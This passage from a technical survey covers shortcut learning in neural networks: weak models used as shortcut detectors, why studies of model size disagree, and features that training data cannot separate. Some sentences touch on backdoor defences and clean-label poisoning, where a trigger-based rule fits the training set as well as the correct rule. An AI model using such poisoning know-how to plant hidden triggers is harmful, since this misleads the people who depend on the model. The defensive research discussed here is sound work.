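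With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs of the largest model reached 100% at a 90% match, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to nearly following the shortcut.

### Weak models as shortcut detectors

Some methods for removing shortcuts assume that weak models learn them readily. They train a deliberately weak model, treat the examples it classifies easily as suspect, and make the main model concentrate on the others. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) uses a low-capacity image network to decide which examples should count for less. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) combines a very small language model with a larger one in a product of experts, the technique that Liu, Wang and colleagues later adapted to backdoors. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*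 (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) trains a small and a large model together and keeps only the large one.

In the bird example, such a method can work without anyone labelling the backgrounds. Suppose a weak model relies on the background and gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on typical photographs and 0.05 on exceptions. If each example's weight is one minus that probability, typical photographs get a weight of 0.05 and exceptions get 0.95. Typical photographs make up 95% of the data, so the two kinds have the same total weight, and the background no longer helps reduce the loss.

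These methods can work only if the weak model learns the shortcut and mostly misses the core feature. If low capacity protected models from shortcuts, the weak model would be a poor detector. This fits the finding that small models trained in the ordinary way do badly on minority groups. It does not mean that small models rely on shortcuts more than large ones do, because the methods are needed only when the large model also relies on the shortcut.

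Limiting a model's training data can also make it weak, without reducing its capacity. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) trains the weak model on only a small sample of the data. A full-sized model can therefore serve as the detector if it learns the shortcut before the task.

One limit of the approach is that a weak model also learns some examples easily because their core features are clear. Anti-backdoor learning reduced accuracy on clean data for a similar reason. The weak model may also be too weak to learn a complicated cue. If the main model is large enough to memorize the exceptions, giving them more weight may help little, as Sagawa and colleagues found with known groups.

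### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what they varied and in what the smallest model could have learned.

| Study | What varied | Core feature within the smallest model's reach | Counterexamples to the cue in training | Effect of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Width or random features | Mostly on CelebA | Few, with extra weight | More reliance |
| Hermann and colleagues | Depth | Yes | Yes | More reliance |
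| Tang and colleagues | Size of a pretrained model | Not for the smaller GPT-2 | None in the prompt | More at the largest OPT size |
| Verma | Linear model or pretrained transformer | Doubtful | Hardly any | Larger loss on new topics |
| Chou and Hoang | Layers and attention heads | Only in some runs | 10% at the highest match | Less reliance, except on one task |

If even the smallest model can use the core feature, added capacity helps little and may increase bias toward the cue, as in the linear task of Hermann and colleagues. If a small model cannot use the core feature, it can rely only on the cue. Most real tasks probably lie in between, which would make some middle size the safest. The results on the bird task suggest this, because worst-group error was lowest with 90 random features, in a range from 1 to 10,000. The best size would then differ from task to task.

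The number and weight of counterexamples affect how much a model relies on a cue, because they are the only training examples on which following the cue increases the loss. A small model will learn the core feature if it must classify them correctly to reach a low loss, but it can leave them misclassified if they are rare and carry no extra weight. A large model can memorize them and still follow the cue on other examples, with almost no increase in loss.

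Comparisons between models of different sizes often vary something else too. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) put a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on every training image, with its position indicating the class, and then tested the networks on images without the square. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least, with fully connected networks in between. Convolutional networks are less suited to detecting position, so the ranking might change with another cue. A higher learning rate increased reliance on the square in every architecture. Two models of different sizes may therefore differ in their reliance on a shortcut because they were trained with different learning rates.

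The result can also depend on how long the models are trained. In the parity task, the two-layer models first followed the shortcut like the others, and some began to recover only after more than 10,000 passes through the data. A study that stopped after a few hundred passes would have found that large and small models relied on the shortcut about equally.

### Rules that the data never separate

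If the cue and the core feature indicate the same label on every training example, a network can reach exactly the same loss using either. No model size can then separate the two rules, because the data contain no evidence for one over the other. Verma makes this argument about the fake-news collection, where no publisher has both true and false articles. Size can still affect which rule a network learns, but only through the tendencies of the architecture and training procedure, which are unrelated to which rule is correct.

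An architecture can determine which rule a network learns by excluding the other, as a convolutional network does when the cue is a position it cannot detect, but the designer must then know the shortcut in advance. The alternative is to collect data in which the two rules disagree. For fake news, Verma suggests articles that a single outlet later retracted or corrected, since these differ in truth but share a house style.

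The same ambiguity arises in a clean-label attack, where a rule that uses the trigger and a rule that ignores it can both fit the whole training set. A defender cannot expect a network to learn the rule that ignores the trigger just because the network is smaller.
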